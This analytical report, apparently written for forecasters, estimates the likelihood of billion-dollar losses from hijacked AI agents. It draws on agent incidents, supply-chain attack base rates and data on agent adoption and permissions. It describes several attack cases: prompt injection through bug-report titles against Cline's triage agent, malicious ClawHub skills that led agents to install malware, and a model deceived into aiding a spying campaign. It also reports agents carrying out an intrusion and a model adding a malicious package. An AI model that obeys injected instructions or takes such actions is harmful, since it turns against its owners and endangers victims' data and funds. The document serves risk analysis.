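In early 2026, attackers began to target the sites where people get add-ons for their agents. Users of OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on their own computers, can add abilities by installing skills from a marketplace called ClawHub. In February, the security company Koi Security checked 2,857 of these skills and found 341 malicious ones, 335 of them apparently from a single campaign. Many included instructions to install another program first, which on Macs was malware that steals passwords and cryptocurrency wallets.

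It is debatable whether these skills compromised any agents. If the user installed the malware by hand, the skill tricked the user, much like the fake coding assignment at Binance. If OpenClaw read the instructions and installed the malware itself, an outsider had used the agent against its owner. Both probably happened, and nobody has reported how many thefts happened each way.

An attack on the coding assistant Cline the same month did less damage but may have used a more worrying method. On 17 February someone used a stolen publishing token to release an unauthorised version, which developers downloaded about 4,000 times in eight hours. It installed OpenClaw on their computers without asking, and apparently did nothing worse. About a week earlier, the researcher Adnan Khan had shown that an outsider could hijack the AI agent Cline used to sort bug reports by writing instructions in a report's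 title, and that this could expose the project's publishing tokens. If the attacker got the token this way, a single prompt injection against one agent put unwanted software on thousands of computers. The attacker chose to install a nearly harmless program, so the damage is a poor measure of what the method could do.

In March attackers published versions of LiteLLM, a library that lets software send requests to many language models, that stole credentials. Mercor, a company that recruits specialists to help train AI models, said it was one of thousands of companies affected. LiteLLM is part of the tooling around many agents, but the malware did not depend on a model doing anything. The April breach at Vercel, in which hackers got in through the AI tool Context AI, is hard to classify for the same reason.

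The OECD's *AI-Assisted Commit Enables North Korean Malware Attack on Crypto Trading Agent* (2026), an AI-generated summary of a case from April, describes how Anthropic's Claude Opus helped write a code change that added a malicious package to an autonomous trading agent. The package gave hackers access to users' wallets, and the summary links it to a North Korean group known as Famous Chollima.

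The trading agent fits the definition of a compromised agent, since its own software served the thieves. It is less clear whether Claude does. It may have picked the package because someone had designed it to attract coding models, or it may just have made a bad choice. Either way, the case meets the causal test on the broad reading. On the strict reading, it would depend on whether the trading agent made the transfers or the hackers used the package's access to empty the wallets themselves. A loss of $1 billion would be enormous for the users of a single trading agent.

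### Cases that fall outside both questions

One theft passed the $100 million threshold and involved AI, but no compromised agent. OECD's *AI-Assisted Code Review Fails to Detect Vulnerability, Enabling $100 Million Bitcoin Theft* (2026) describes how Coinkite, the Canadian company that makes the Coldcard bitcoin wallet, used AI tools to review the wallet's built-in software. The tools missed a critical flaw in how components interacted, and attackers exploited it to steal over $100 million in bitcoin. A forecasting question about losses to which "an AI failure contributed" would count this theft, which is a good reason not to use that wording.

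In other cases the attackers ran the AI. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed a spying campaign that had targeted about thirty organisations and succeeded against a small number of them. It attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The hackers were Claude's users, and it did what they wanted, though they persuaded it to help by pretending to be security testers. One could argue that this deception turned Claude against its maker, but if deceiving one's own agent counted as compromising it, almost every criminal use of a commercial model would qualify.

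The definition also excludes a breach reported to Spain's data regulator, the theft of more than 600,000 card records, and an attempted attack on the AI search company Perplexity, because in none of them did an outsider hijack the victim's agent.

In the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents did the harmful work themselves, so it meets the condition that the Binance case fails on the strict reading. It still falls outside both questions because it had no outside attacker. A forecaster interested in harm from agents, whether or not somebody hijacked them, would need a separate question.

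### Verdicts

So far, no public case combines a loss of $1 billion with a hijacked agent that played the decisive role. The known losses are small in the cases where a compromised agent's role is clearest, and the AI tool's role is unclear in the one case with a very large loss. No case comes near $100 billion. Lowering the threshold to $100 million would not change any of the verdicts below on present evidence, although Salesloft Drift might pass if someone added up the victims' costs.

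| Case | Known size | Part played by the AI | Public attribution of that part | Broad reading, $1 billion | Strict reading, $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binance, October 2026 | About $6.34 billion | Internal tool helped attackers reach two developers' devices | Yes, by the victim | Yes, provisionally | No |
| Salesloft Drift, August 2025 | Over 700 organisations potentially affected; no total loss published | Attackers stole the chat agent's tokens | Yes, by the company and Google | No, too small | No |
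| Nx, August 2025 | 2,349 secrets leaked; no total loss published | Coding assistants searched victims' computers | Yes, by security researchers | No, too small | No |
| ClawHub skills, February 2026 | 341 malicious skills; no total loss published | Skills served as bait or misdirected the agent | Partly, by Koi Security | No, too small | No |
| Cline, February 2026 | About 4,000 downloads; little direct harm | Hijacked agent may have exposed a publishing token | Partly, by a researcher | No, too small | No |
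| LiteLLM, March 2026 | Thousands of companies, according to one victim | Attackers corrupted a library that agents use | Yes, but no model took part | No, no evidence of sufficient loss | No |
| Crypto trading agent, April 2026 | No total loss established | Malicious package inside the agent exposed wallets | Reported in an OECD summary | No, no evidence of sufficient loss | No |
| Coldcard, 2026 | Over $100 million | AI review missed a flaw | Reported in an OECD summary | No, AI not compromised | No |
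| Spying campaign, disclosed November 2025 | About thirty targets, few breached | Attackers' own agent did most of the work | Yes, by Anthropic | No, attackers ran the AI | No |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Systems at two companies compromised | OpenAI's agents carried out the intrusion | Yes | No, no outside attacker | No |

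## Base rates from software supply chain attacks

A forecaster needs a larger set of events than the Binance theft alone to start estimating a rate. Software supply chain attacks are probably the most similar.

### Why the comparison works, and where it fails

GAO's *SolarWinds Cyberattack Demands Significant Federal and Private Sector Response* describes a well-known supply chain attack. Beginning in February 2020, intruders hid code in a file that went into updates for Orion, SolarWinds' network monitoring program. SolarWinds unknowingly sent the updates to nearly 18,000 customers. The code gave the intruders remote access to systems where customers installed the update. Nobody had to click on a bad link, because customers already trusted the vendor's updates.

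An attacker who corrupts a popular agent or plug-in similarly gains whatever access its users have given it. The corruption can also pass through several products. According to SC Media's *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations* (2026), hackers reached the LiteLLM library in March by compromising Trivy, a security scanner. LiteLLM's build system then installed the bad version of Trivy automatically. The malicious LiteLLM releases were available for only 40 minutes, but the security company CloudSEK estimates that they affected 2,500 organisations. That figure is a reconstruction of who was exposed, not a count of confirmed victims.

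The comparison fails for prompt injection, because an attacker can mislead an agent without changing its code. A company can check an update's digital signature to confirm that nobody has altered it since the vendor signed it, but this doesn't help when unaltered software reads a malicious email. Stopping the attack is also harder, because no registry can withdraw an email or a web page. In March 2026, by contrast, the package registry npm removed malicious versions of axios, a popular software library, within three hours. But a hidden instruction may work on one agent and fail on another, while a corrupted update usually behaves the same way on every machine.

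The history of supply chain attacks is a fair guide to attacks on agent tooling but a poor guide to prompt injection. It also covers all kinds of software, and only some future attacks will involve agents, so the rate of past attacks is only one input to a forecast about agents.

### The large cases since 2017

In June 2017, attackers used the update servers of a small Ukrainian software firm to release NotPetya, malware that scrambled data beyond recovery and reached at least 65 countries. In *Rewriting History*, Johansmeyer (2026) collected loss estimates for 24 cyber catastrophes since 1998 and chose the White House's figure of $10 billion for NotPetya.

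The SolarWinds intruders were spies who ignored most of the 18,000 customers they could have entered. CRN's *SolarWinds Hack Could Cost Cyber Insurance Firms $90 Million* gives estimates of 40 to 250 organisations breached. Bloomberg Law's *Insurers’ Bill for SolarWinds Hack Estimated at Just $90 Million* (2021) notes that many were federal agencies, which typically don't buy cyber insurance, so the total loss was higher than the estimated $90 million insured loss. According to Insurance Business' *SolarWinds trojan hack could cost cyber insurers £66 million*, the two companies behind that estimate also concluded that losses would have exceeded $200 million if the attackers had tried to destroy networks and interrupt business. These figures point to a total loss of between $100 million and $200 million.

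In July 2021 the ransomware gang REvil exploited flaws in Kaseya VSA, a program that IT companies use to manage their customers' computers. The gang locked the files of up to 1,500 businesses and demanded $70 million for a key to unlock them all. There is no reliable total for the losses, but they could plausibly have reached $100 million, an average of about $67,000 per business.

In May 2023 the Clop gang exploited a previously unknown flaw in MOVEit, a file-transfer program, and copied data from more than 2,000 organisations. Johansmeyer estimates the loss at $1 billion.

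The theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in February 2025 had only one victim. *Batten Down Your Packages* (Vanderlee and Carrera, 2026) describes a theft that matches it but does not name the exchange. North Korean hackers compromised a developer's machine at the company that supplied the victim's wallet software, altered the software to change the victim's transactions, and took about $1.4 billion. Strictly, a supply chain attack reaches many victims, but Bybit belongs on the list because the hackers corrupted a component that the exchange trusted. Someone who hijacks a company's payment agent might also target a single rich victim.

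Shai-Hulud, a worm (malware that spreads by itself), appeared in September 2025. It steals developers' credentials and uses them to publish infected versions of their packages. Flare's *Supply Chain Ransomware* dates further waves to November 2025 and to April and May 2026. In May the hacking group TeamPCP released the worm's code, and copycats soon used it.

The largest attacks of 2026 had enormous reach:

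- Axios has more than 100 million downloads a week. Google helped affected customers in at least 13 countries.
- In August, the ChainDrop worm infected over 400 packages with two billion monthly installs, according to Muncaster (2026), in *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs*. TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages* gives a count three times as high.
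- In October, a ransomware group used one maritime IT provider to get into more than 40 ports and shipping companies, as reported by Cimpanu (2026), in *Supply chain attack lets ransomware group inside 40+ shipping companies*.
- In November, an attacker sent a malicious update for the security program cPGuard to nearly 3,000 servers, according to Zorz (2026), in *Poisoned cPGuard update hits thousands of web hosting servers*.

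No one has established the total loss from any of these attacks. LiteLLM's 2,500 organisations would have to lose an average of $40,000 each to reach $100 million, and many may have lost nothing.

The Binance theft is not on the list. Tom's Hardware's *$6 billion Binance heist began with fake job interviews* mentions a malicious download of Homebrew, but the attackers had not corrupted the version that other companies rely on.

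| Case | Reach | Best loss estimate | Over $100 million? | Over $1 billion? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NotPetya, 2017 | At least 65 countries | $10 billion | Yes | Yes |
| SolarWinds, 2020 | Nearly 18,000 received the update; 40 to 250 breached | $90 million insured | Probably | No |
| Kaseya, 2021 | Up to 1,500 businesses | No reliable total | Probably | Unlikely |
| MOVEit, 2023 | More than 2,000 organisations | $1 billion | Yes | Borderline |
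| Bybit, 2025 | One exchange | $1.4 billion | Yes | Yes |
| Shai-Hulud, 2025 | Several waves of infected packages | No reliable total | Unknown | Unlikely |
| LiteLLM, 2026 | About 2,500 organisations exposed | No reliable total | Unknown | Unlikely |
| Axios, 2026 | Over 100 million weekly downloads | No reliable total | Unknown | Unlikely |
| ChainDrop, 2026 | 400 to 1,300 packages | No reliable total | Unknown | Unlikely |

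### Why estimates of the same loss differ

Estimates of the losses from NotPetya range from $1.2 billion to $57 billion. The lowest, which the Council on Foreign Relations reported in a review of 2017, included only what companies had disclosed by then, and more disclosures followed. Six of the largest losses, from $870 million at the drug company Merck to $129 million at the consumer goods company Reckitt Benckiser, total about $2.3 billion. The White House's estimate of $10 billion must therefore consist mostly of losses elsewhere, many of them unpublished.

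Johansmeyer set aside estimates of $3 billion and $57 billion, both from the same study, as outliers. The remaining estimates run from $8 billion to $10 billion, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because the $8 billion figure was an off-the-cuff remark Johansmeyer himself had made at an insurance workshop.

Johansmeyer's table lists a loss of $1 billion for MOVEit, but the highest estimate is almost sixteen times that. Analysts had multiplied the number of stolen records by $165, IBM's standard cost per record, and got totals of $9.9 billion to $15.8 billion. Johansmeyer tested this method on one victim, the insurer Wilton Re, and got a loss of $198 million. That is nearly 80% of the company's life and health premiums for 2022, which seems far too high for a data breach. He then asked several insurers, who put insured losses at about $700 million and all thought the total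 was below $1 billion, so MOVEit's place above the threshold is doubtful.

The two model questions make this harder because they count only direct losses. The shipping company Maersk reported $200 million to $300 million in lost revenue and cleanup costs from NotPetya, and only the cleanup costs would count. NotPetya would probably still pass the $1 billion threshold, since a tenth of its estimated total is enough, but MOVEit probably wouldn't.

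### From a count to a probability

If events happen independently and at a constant average rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance of seeing at least one is

P(at least one in t years) = 1 - exp(-rate x t)

The term exp(-rate x t) is the chance of no events in time t. For example, four events in ten years give a rate of 0.4 a year. The chance of none in the next year is exp(-0.4), or 67%, so the chance of at least one is 33%. This is lower than 40% because some years will have two or more events. Over three years, the chance of at least one rises to 70%.

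The list covers nearly ten years, from 2017 to 2026. Three events reached $1 billion if MOVEit counts, or 0.3 a year, which gives a 26% chance of at least one in the next year. Five events probably reached $100 million, or 0.5 a year, which gives a 39% chance.

Log4Shell, a flaw in a very widely used free logging library, might also belong on the list, although it was not a single incident under the rules of the model questions because many unconnected attackers exploited it. The flaw became public in December 2021. ITPro's *The open source ecosystem is booming thanks to AI* reports 42 million downloads of vulnerable versions of the library in 2025, years after fixes became available.

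A backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression tool found in most versions of Linux, nearly became one of the worst supply chain attacks. Someone spent about two years earning the maintainer's trust before adding it. In March 2024 an engineer investigating slow logins found the backdoor before it had spread widely. Nobody lost a large sum, so the case adds nothing to a count of large losses. But a forecaster who thinks there was a 50% chance of a $1 billion loss could reasonably count it as half an event.

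In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Johansmeyer puts the loss at $1.7 billion, although another credible estimate was $5.4 billion. The outage is good evidence of how much damage one bad update can do, but it isn't evidence of how often attackers manage to send one, because no attacker was involved.

| Threshold | What counts | Events in ten years | Rate per year | Chance in the next year |
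|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | NotPetya and Bybit | 2 | 0.2 | 18% |
| $1 billion | The same, plus MOVEit | 3 | 0.3 | 26% |
| $1 billion | The same, plus CrowdStrike | 4 | 0.4 | 33% |
| $1 billion | The same, plus Log4Shell and XZ Utils | 6 | 0.6 | 45% |
| $100 million | NotPetya, MOVEit and Bybit | 3 | 0.3 | 26% |
| $100 million | The same, plus SolarWinds and Kaseya | 5 | 0.5 | 39% |
| $100 million | The same, plus all three borderline cases | 8 | 0.8 | 55% |

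The estimated chance of a $1 billion attack in the next year ranges from 18% to 45%, depending on which cases are counted. Even with an agreed list, the small number of events leaves the rate uncertain. Three events in ten years give a 95% confidence interval of about 0.06 to 0.88 events a year, or a 6% to 58% chance of at least one in the next year. With five events, that chance ranges from 15% to 69%.

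Starting the count in 2017 also makes the rate look higher, because NotPetya happened that year. If the count began in January 2018, there would be two events of $1 billion in nine years, and the chance of another in the next year would fall to 20%.

The independence assumption is also doubtful. The same group may attack repeatedly, as TeamPCP did from February to May 2026, and others copy methods that work. For a given average rate, clustering leaves more years with no event, so the chance of at least one in a year is lower than the Poisson formula gives.

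### Heavy-tailed losses

NotPetya accounts for about four-fifths of the combined losses from the three events that reached $1 billion. This is typical of a heavy-tailed distribution, in which a few extreme values make up much of the total. *The Nature of Losses from Cyber-Related Events* (2022) analysed data in which 1.4% of losses exceeded $100 million and 0.17% exceeded $1 billion. The mean loss was about 160 times the median and higher than 90% of individual losses. *IRIS2020 Xtreme* (2020), Cyentia Institute's study of extreme losses over five years, linked state-affiliated attackers to one in five cases and 43% of the money lost.

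Average breach costs are a poor guide to major incidents. Security Management's *Threat Actors Embrace AI* (2026) reports that IBM's latest figure for the average cost of a data breach is $6 million, up from $4.99 million a year earlier. That 20% increase indicates little about how often a breach costs $1 billion.

Statisticians often describe a heavy tail with a power law, in which the chance that a loss exceeds x is proportional to x^(-a). A smaller exponent a makes extreme losses more likely. If a is 1 or less, the distribution has an infinite mean, and the average of the recorded losses never stabilizes because occasional huge losses keep raising it.

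Based on the two percentages above, losses over $1 billion were about 8.2 times rarer than losses over $100 million, so the exponent is roughly 0.92, the base-10 logarithm of 8.2. *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (2021) used a more formal method and also concluded that cyber losses generally have an infinite mean, regardless of business sector or type of risk. But Dacorogna, Debbabi and Kratz found a finite mean for losses reported in complaints to France's Gendarmerie Nationale (*Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk*, 2022). The difference may come from the data, since a police force probably receives many complaints from individuals and small firms but few about the largest corporate losses.

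This disagreement matters little at $1 billion, where there are past events to count, but a great deal at $100 billion, where there are none. If supply chain attacks cause a $1 billion loss 0.3 times a year and the exponent is 0.92, they should cause a $100 billion loss about 0.004 times a year, or once in 230 years. With an exponent of 1.5, which gives a finite mean, the figure is once in about 3,300 years. Nobody has enough data on losses of that size to choose confidently between these figures.

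The same data suggest that the list is missing cases at the lower threshold. If losses over $100 million are 8.2 times as common as losses over $1 billion, three events at the higher threshold imply about 25 at the lower one, but the list has only five. Johansmeyer points out that smaller events tend to get little public attention. Twenty-five events in ten years would give a 92% chance of at least one in the next year, instead of 39%. That is probably too high, because the ratio comes from cyber losses of every kind and may not hold for supply chain attacks. A rate of about one a year, which gives 63%, seems a better guess than either.

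### Other comparison classes

A forecaster could count every kind of cyber catastrophe. Johansmeyer lists 24 from 1998 to 2025, each of which cost its many victims a total of at least $800 million in 2025 dollars. That is 0.86 a year over 28 years, which implies a 58% chance of at least one in the next year. However, 14 of the 24 happened by 2004, and many of those were email worms such as ILOVEYOU. Only six happened from 2017 to 2025, and that lower rate implies a 49% chance.

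Verisk's *Could NotPetya's Tail Be Growing?* counts about a dozen events of at least $500 million in 20 years and gives a chance of 45%. Johansmeyer finds 20 between 1998 and 2017, even though his threshold is higher. Part of the difference may come from his sources. For eight of the events, he relies on a single security firm, Mi2g, which critics accused of spreading fear.

His six recent events include ransomware attacks in 2024 on Change Healthcare, which processes medical claims, and CDK, which provides software to car dealers. He puts their losses at $1.6 billion and $1 billion. Thousands of customers lost a service they depended on, but the attackers did not use that service to enter the customers' own systems. If these two attacks count as supply chain attacks, the list has five events of $1 billion or more, and the chance rises from 26% to 39%.

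The narrower list seems more useful for forecasting agent incidents. An attacker who corrupts an agent uses access that the victim has already granted, as the SolarWinds and Bybit attackers did. An email worm had to trick each new victim, and an attack like the one on CDK does harm by shutting down a service. The broader classes are mainly useful as a check, because a $1 billion supply chain attack should be no more likely than a $1 billion cyber event of any kind.

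The choice of period matters as much as the choice of events. Johansmeyer emphasises that catastrophes have become far less severe since 2007. The Loop's *Recent cyber catastrophes show an intensifying trend* finds that cyber catastrophes have become smaller but seemingly more frequent, with four since May 2023. Four events are weak evidence of a trend, especially when the period begins with one of them.

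### Whether the rate is rising

Malicious packages have become much more common. The security company Sonatype found 454,648 new ones in 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 454,000+ Malicious Open Source Packages*. That is 37% of the 1,233,219 that Sonatype's *2026 State of the Software Supply Chain* counts since 2019. Vanderlee and Carrera cite a separate count by the Open Source Security Foundation, which rose by 1,444% from 2024 to 2025.

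Large losses did not rise fifteenfold, and the number of malicious packages can also fall sharply. Crowdfund Insider's *Sonatype IDs 21,764 Open Source Malware Packages in Q1* (2026) gives a first-quarter total that is less than a fifth of the quarterly average for 2025. Yet the LiteLLM and axios attacks both took place in that quarter. One corrupted version of a popular package can do more harm than thousands of obscure fake packages. Sonatype co-founder Brian Fox said in the company's announcement (2026) that the biggest attacks succeeded because they abused trusted package names, tools and release processes.

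The share of breaches that involve a third party has also increased. Verizon's annual study put it at 15% in 2024 and 30% in 2025, according to Security Management's *Verizon 2025 DBIR* (2025), and the National Law Review reports 48% for 2026. This category is much broader than supply chain attacks and includes, for example, cases in which attackers reused stolen passwords on a supplier's system. The share can also rise even if the number of third-party breaches does not.

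Vanderlee and Carrera distinguish two kinds of attack, which helps explain why large losses have not kept pace with the number of attacks. Attacks on open-source packages are growing quickly, but they are easy to notice, and defenders often discover them within hours. Tampering with a vendor's own code or update system remains rare, and most of the recent cases were espionage against a few chosen targets. NotPetya, SolarWinds and Bybit all involved this kind of tampering. Attacks on open-source packages have not yet caused a known loss of $1 billion.

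TeamPCP sells the credentials it steals or shares them with ransomware gangs, so the worst losses may come months after the original attack, when they are harder to trace back to it. Vanderlee and Carrera expect AI to speed up attacks on open-source software, partly because coding agents sometimes add malicious packages to projects. But defences have improved. In July 2026, npm stopped running packages' installation scripts by default, and Dependabot, a tool that updates software automatically, began waiting three days before proposing a new version. Malicious versions that stay available for only a few hours should now reach fewer victims.

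It seems reasonable to raise the rate of $1 billion supply chain attacks from 0.3 to about 0.4 a year, which gives a 33% chance of at least one in 2027. A much larger increase would need evidence that attacks on packages are causing losses on that scale.

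## How fast the use of AI agents is growing

The rate of 0.4 supply chain attacks a year comes mostly from years when few companies used agents. The part of the risk that involves agents should grow as companies use more of them, much as a town with ten car crashes a year should expect more if its traffic doubles. A forecaster therefore has to scale the past rate by exposure, which is the number of agents in use, weighted by what they can reach and do. If risk is proportional to exposure, then

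hazard rate next year = hazard rate this year x (exposure next year / exposure this year)

Measuring exposure takes four numbers:

- how many agents are in use;
- how many systems each one can reach;
- how many kinds of action each may take without approval;
- how many agents share the same model, connector or host.

The first three factors multiply, so if a company doubles its agents and gives each one access to twice as many systems, its exposure roughly quadruples. Shared parts mainly affect the size of the largest incident, because an attacker who corrupts one may reach every agent that uses it.

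### How many businesses use agents

Official surveys are the most representative source, but most of their questions are about AI in general. One that covers agents is DSIT's *AI Adoption Research* (2026), a British government survey of 3,500 firms conducted from February to May 2025. It found that 16% used AI and that 7% of those used agentic AI, or about 1% of all firms. The interviewers spoke to whoever was responsible for technology, so they would have missed agents that staff used without permission.

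Britain's Office for National Statistics reports that the share of firms with ten or more employees using AI rose from about 12% in September 2023 to 35% in June 2026, but only 10% of the firms using AI said they used it extensively.

The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts the share of U.S. firms using AI at between 17% and 20% from December to early May. TechInformed reports just over 21% for the second quarter. Growth was faster before that, with Allen's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (2026) finding a 68% rise in the year to September 2025, after which the survey's method changed.

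Large firms matter most for a forecast about billion-dollar losses, and they are more likely than smaller firms to use AI. According to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, the 18% of firms that used AI around the end of 2025 accounted for 32% of employment. Among very large firms in information, professional services and finance, 50% to 60% used AI.

Surveys of senior executives give much higher figures than the Census Bureau does. The ONS cites one in which 78% of US firms reported using AI. A forecaster who took an early figure from the Census Bureau and a later one from such a survey would mistake the difference between the surveys for a fourfold increase in use.

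### Coding agents and the S-shaped curve

Developers' own data cover agents specifically. OpenAI has published frequent counts of weekly users of Codex, its coding agent. Fortune (2026) reported 1.6 million on 4 March. Business Today's *OpenAI Codex celebrates 3 million weekly users* (2026) reported 3 million on 8 April, and Neowin's *OpenAI's Codex hits 4 million weekly active users* reported 4 million two weeks later. On 2 June, OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) put the number at over 5 million. By 21 August it was 20 million, according to the Chinese news site 虎嗅网's *OpenAI Codex活跃用户破2000万，Claude Code增速放缓* (2026).

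New technologies often spread along an S-shaped curve. Growth is nearly exponential at first, then slows as fewer potential users remain. The usual formula is the logistic curve:

N(t) = K / (1 + exp(-r(t - m)))

N is the number of users at time t, K is the ceiling, r is the early growth rate, and m is the midpoint, when N reaches half of K. While N is far below K, the formula is almost the same as K x exp(r(t - m)). Doubling K and moving m later by ln(2)/r leaves this approximation unchanged, so early data cannot show which ceiling is right.

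Rearranging the formula gives ln(N/(K - N)) = r(t - m), which is a straight line in t. A forecaster can therefore assume a ceiling K and fit a line through the transformed counts. The table shows the fits for three ceilings, using only the four counts up to 2 June. All figures are in millions of weekly users.

| | 4 March | 8 April | 22 April | 2 June | 21 August |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported | 1.6 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 20 |
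| Curve with a ceiling of 5.5 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 3.8 | 5.0 | 5.5 |
| Curve with a ceiling of 20 | 1.8 | 2.9 | 3.4 | 5.5 | 11 |
| Curve with a ceiling of 100 | 1.8 | 2.8 | 3.4 | 5.6 | 14 |

The curve with the lowest ceiling fits best, with a growth rate of 3.6% a day and a midpoint in late March. In April growth was still speeding up, so a forecaster would have seen no ceiling. By June a forecaster could have concluded that Codex had nearly run out of new users. Even the curve with a ceiling of 100 million is too low for August, and it misses the early counts by up to 16%.

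The logistic curve assumes a fixed ceiling, but OpenAI probably raised it. In July, according to 董's *单周暴涨2.5倍、5个月涨了7倍！OpenAI的Codex用户已突破800万*, the company released a new model, merged the Codex app into ChatGPT's desktop app and launched ChatGPT Work, an agent for office tasks. The scope of the user count also changed. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s agents hit 10 million users as ChatGPT Work push accelerates* (2026) notes that the July figure of 10 million covers both Codex and ChatGPT Work, and the August figure probably does as well.

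Outside estimates of growth are lower than OpenAI's. TickerTrends, a tracking company quoted by 虎嗅网, found growth of 20.8% for Codex and 5.2% for Anthropic's Claude Code in the four weeks to 10 August. OpenAI's counts imply that its users doubled in the month after 21 July. TickerTrends and OpenAI may be measuring different things, but the gap is a reason not to extrapolate from OpenAI's milestones alone.

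A percentage is easier to project because it has a known upper limit. Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) reports that about 17% of active ChatGPT and Codex users at outside organisations used Codex in June, up from almost none in August 2025. That share can rise sixfold at most. When a share grows more slowly, the assumed ceiling has little effect on a one-year forecast. A curve through the two ONS figures gives 47% of British firms using AI by mid-2027 if the ceiling is 100%, and 41% if it is 50%.

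One user can run several agents at once, so the number of users doesn't show how many agents are running. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that the heaviest users among its own staff regularly generate more than 60 hours of agent work a day by running agents in parallel. Tasks are also getting longer. By May, about a quarter of sampled individual users had given Codex at least one task that would take a person more than eight hours, by a model's estimate. An agent that works longer reads more outside text and makes more tool calls before anyone looks at the result.

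### Connectors and skills

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024, is a standard way to connect agents to other software. A developer who wants agents to use a mailbox or a database writes a small program called an MCP server, which offers tools such as "send email". Any agent that supports MCP can look up and use the tools on any MCP server, so the number of servers gives some idea of how many systems agents can reach.

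*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, counted 177,436 public tools for AI agents in February 2026, 36 times as many as in January 2025. Downloads of the servers that provide these tools rose from 80,000 to 14 million over the same period. The number of people using the tools probably grew much less, because developers often install a server again on each new virtual machine, and each installation counts as a download.

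*Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol* (Tang, Chen and Xiao, 2026) reports 1.33 million tools on 124,267 servers. This is more than seven times Stein's count, but the two studies selected servers differently, so the gap doesn't show that the number of tools rose that much between February and October. Stein kept 19,388 of 73,338 possible servers, leaving out any that no GitHub user had starred. Tang and colleagues searched 17 marketplaces and kept every project with accessible code. Many of their tools duplicate one another, including 18 that send email through Gmail.

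Counts of agent skills are just as hard to compare. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) collected 42,447 skills from two marketplaces in December 2025, about two months after Claude Code introduced them, and kept 31,132 after filtering. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) cites a count of 238,180 by March, but that count also covered GitHub. The best evidence of rapid growth is the same paper's comparison of two crawls of a single marketplace, which found 15,082 skills and then 73,193 a month later.

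OpenAI's *From assistance to execution* (2026) reports that only 9% of active users at typical business customers use plug-ins each week, and 3% use skills. At the tenth of firms that use AI most heavily, the figures are 21% and 19%. Among OpenAI's own employees, 95% use plug-ins. If plug-in use at typical firms rose even halfway to that level, their agents could reach many more systems without any increase in the number of users.

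### Agents that can spend money

Stein found 1,578 MCP servers with payment tools in February 2026, up from 47 in January 2025. This 34-fold increase is about the same as for tools in general, so it doesn't show that developers were especially interested in payments. However, finance has far more tools that take action than other high-stakes occupations.

In August 2026, Binance introduced Agent OS, which connects AI applications to its trading systems (Binance, 2026). Users can authorise agents such as ChatGPT or Claude Code to trade from a separate sub-account (Сизов, 2026, *Binance дозволяє ШІ ботам торгувати криптовалютами*). The exchange blocks withdrawals from these sub-accounts by default. Users choose whether to approve each order. Binance does not limit how much an agent can trade or lose, so the effective limit is the amount the user deposits.

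These rules would limit the damage from many attacks. A hijacker could not send the coins directly to himself, but he might make the agent buy an obscure coin from him at an inflated price. To cause a $1 billion loss this way, he would need to hijack 100,000 agents holding $10,000 each, for example through a connector they all used. Binance might struggle to tell a hijacking from a bad trade, because it can see an agent's trades but not its reasoning, which happens on the user's computer or in the AI application.

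OECD's *Binance Launches Agent OS Allowing AI Agents to Trade Without Built-In* (2026) classifies Agent OS as a hazard and mentions no losses. Binance's description of the October theft does not link it to Agent OS.

### What agents may do without approval

Nobody has surveyed the permissions of a representative sample of deployed agents, but several studies offer partial evidence. Stein sorted agents' tools into those that read data, those that analyse it and those that change something, such as by editing a file or sending an email. Tools that change something rose from 27% of downloads in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Among tools from registered companies, their share rose from 21% to 71%. These shares are calculated as if everyone who installs a server uses all its tools equally, which is unlikely, but the rise is too large for uneven use to explain.

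Half of downloads were for general-purpose tools, which let an agent control a web browser or run any code. These tools are hard to restrict. A company can forbid an agent to use a tool that transfers cryptocurrency, but if the agent has a browser, it may be able to make the same transfer through a website.

Default permissions are often broad. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) quotes documentation stating that an MCP server on a user's own computer "runs with your user account permissions", so it can open any file the user can unless something else restricts it. Similarly, *Beyond Maliciousness* explains that the specification for skills includes only an optional list of pre-approved tools, so before installing a skill, users usually cannot see everything it might do.

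Human approval is common, according to people who deploy AI. In DSIT's survey, 84% of firms using AI said a person provided some input or checking, and only 2% said nobody did. Most of those firms used AI to write text, so their answers may not apply to agents. Stein cites a survey of practitioners in which 68% restricted their agents, typically to ten steps or fewer before a person intervened. An agent can still do serious harm in ten steps. A hijacked agent, for example, might need only three to steal a password from a mailbox.

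MCP leaves the design of approval steps to each developer. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi, 2026) examines 1,723 applications on GitHub and notes that developers have no conventions to follow for human oversight. A user who has to approve dozens of harmless requests a day may also stop reading them.

### How many agents share the same parts

Agents' use is spread fairly widely across individual connectors. Tang and colleagues found at least one alternative for 98.5% of tools, so an attacker who corrupts a typical connector will reach few agents. The software layers beneath the connectors have far fewer suppliers. Majeed and colleagues found that 81.1% of applications communicate with servers through one of MCP's official software kits. A flaw in a popular kit could affect thousands of otherwise unrelated applications.

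Hosting is even more concentrated. *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (2026) sampled 179 MCP servers that agents reach over the internet and found that Cloudflare hosted 85.5% of those that responded. This may make small incidents rarer, since Cloudflare can probably defend a server better than a hobbyist can, but a successful attack on Cloudflare could affect most of these servers at once.

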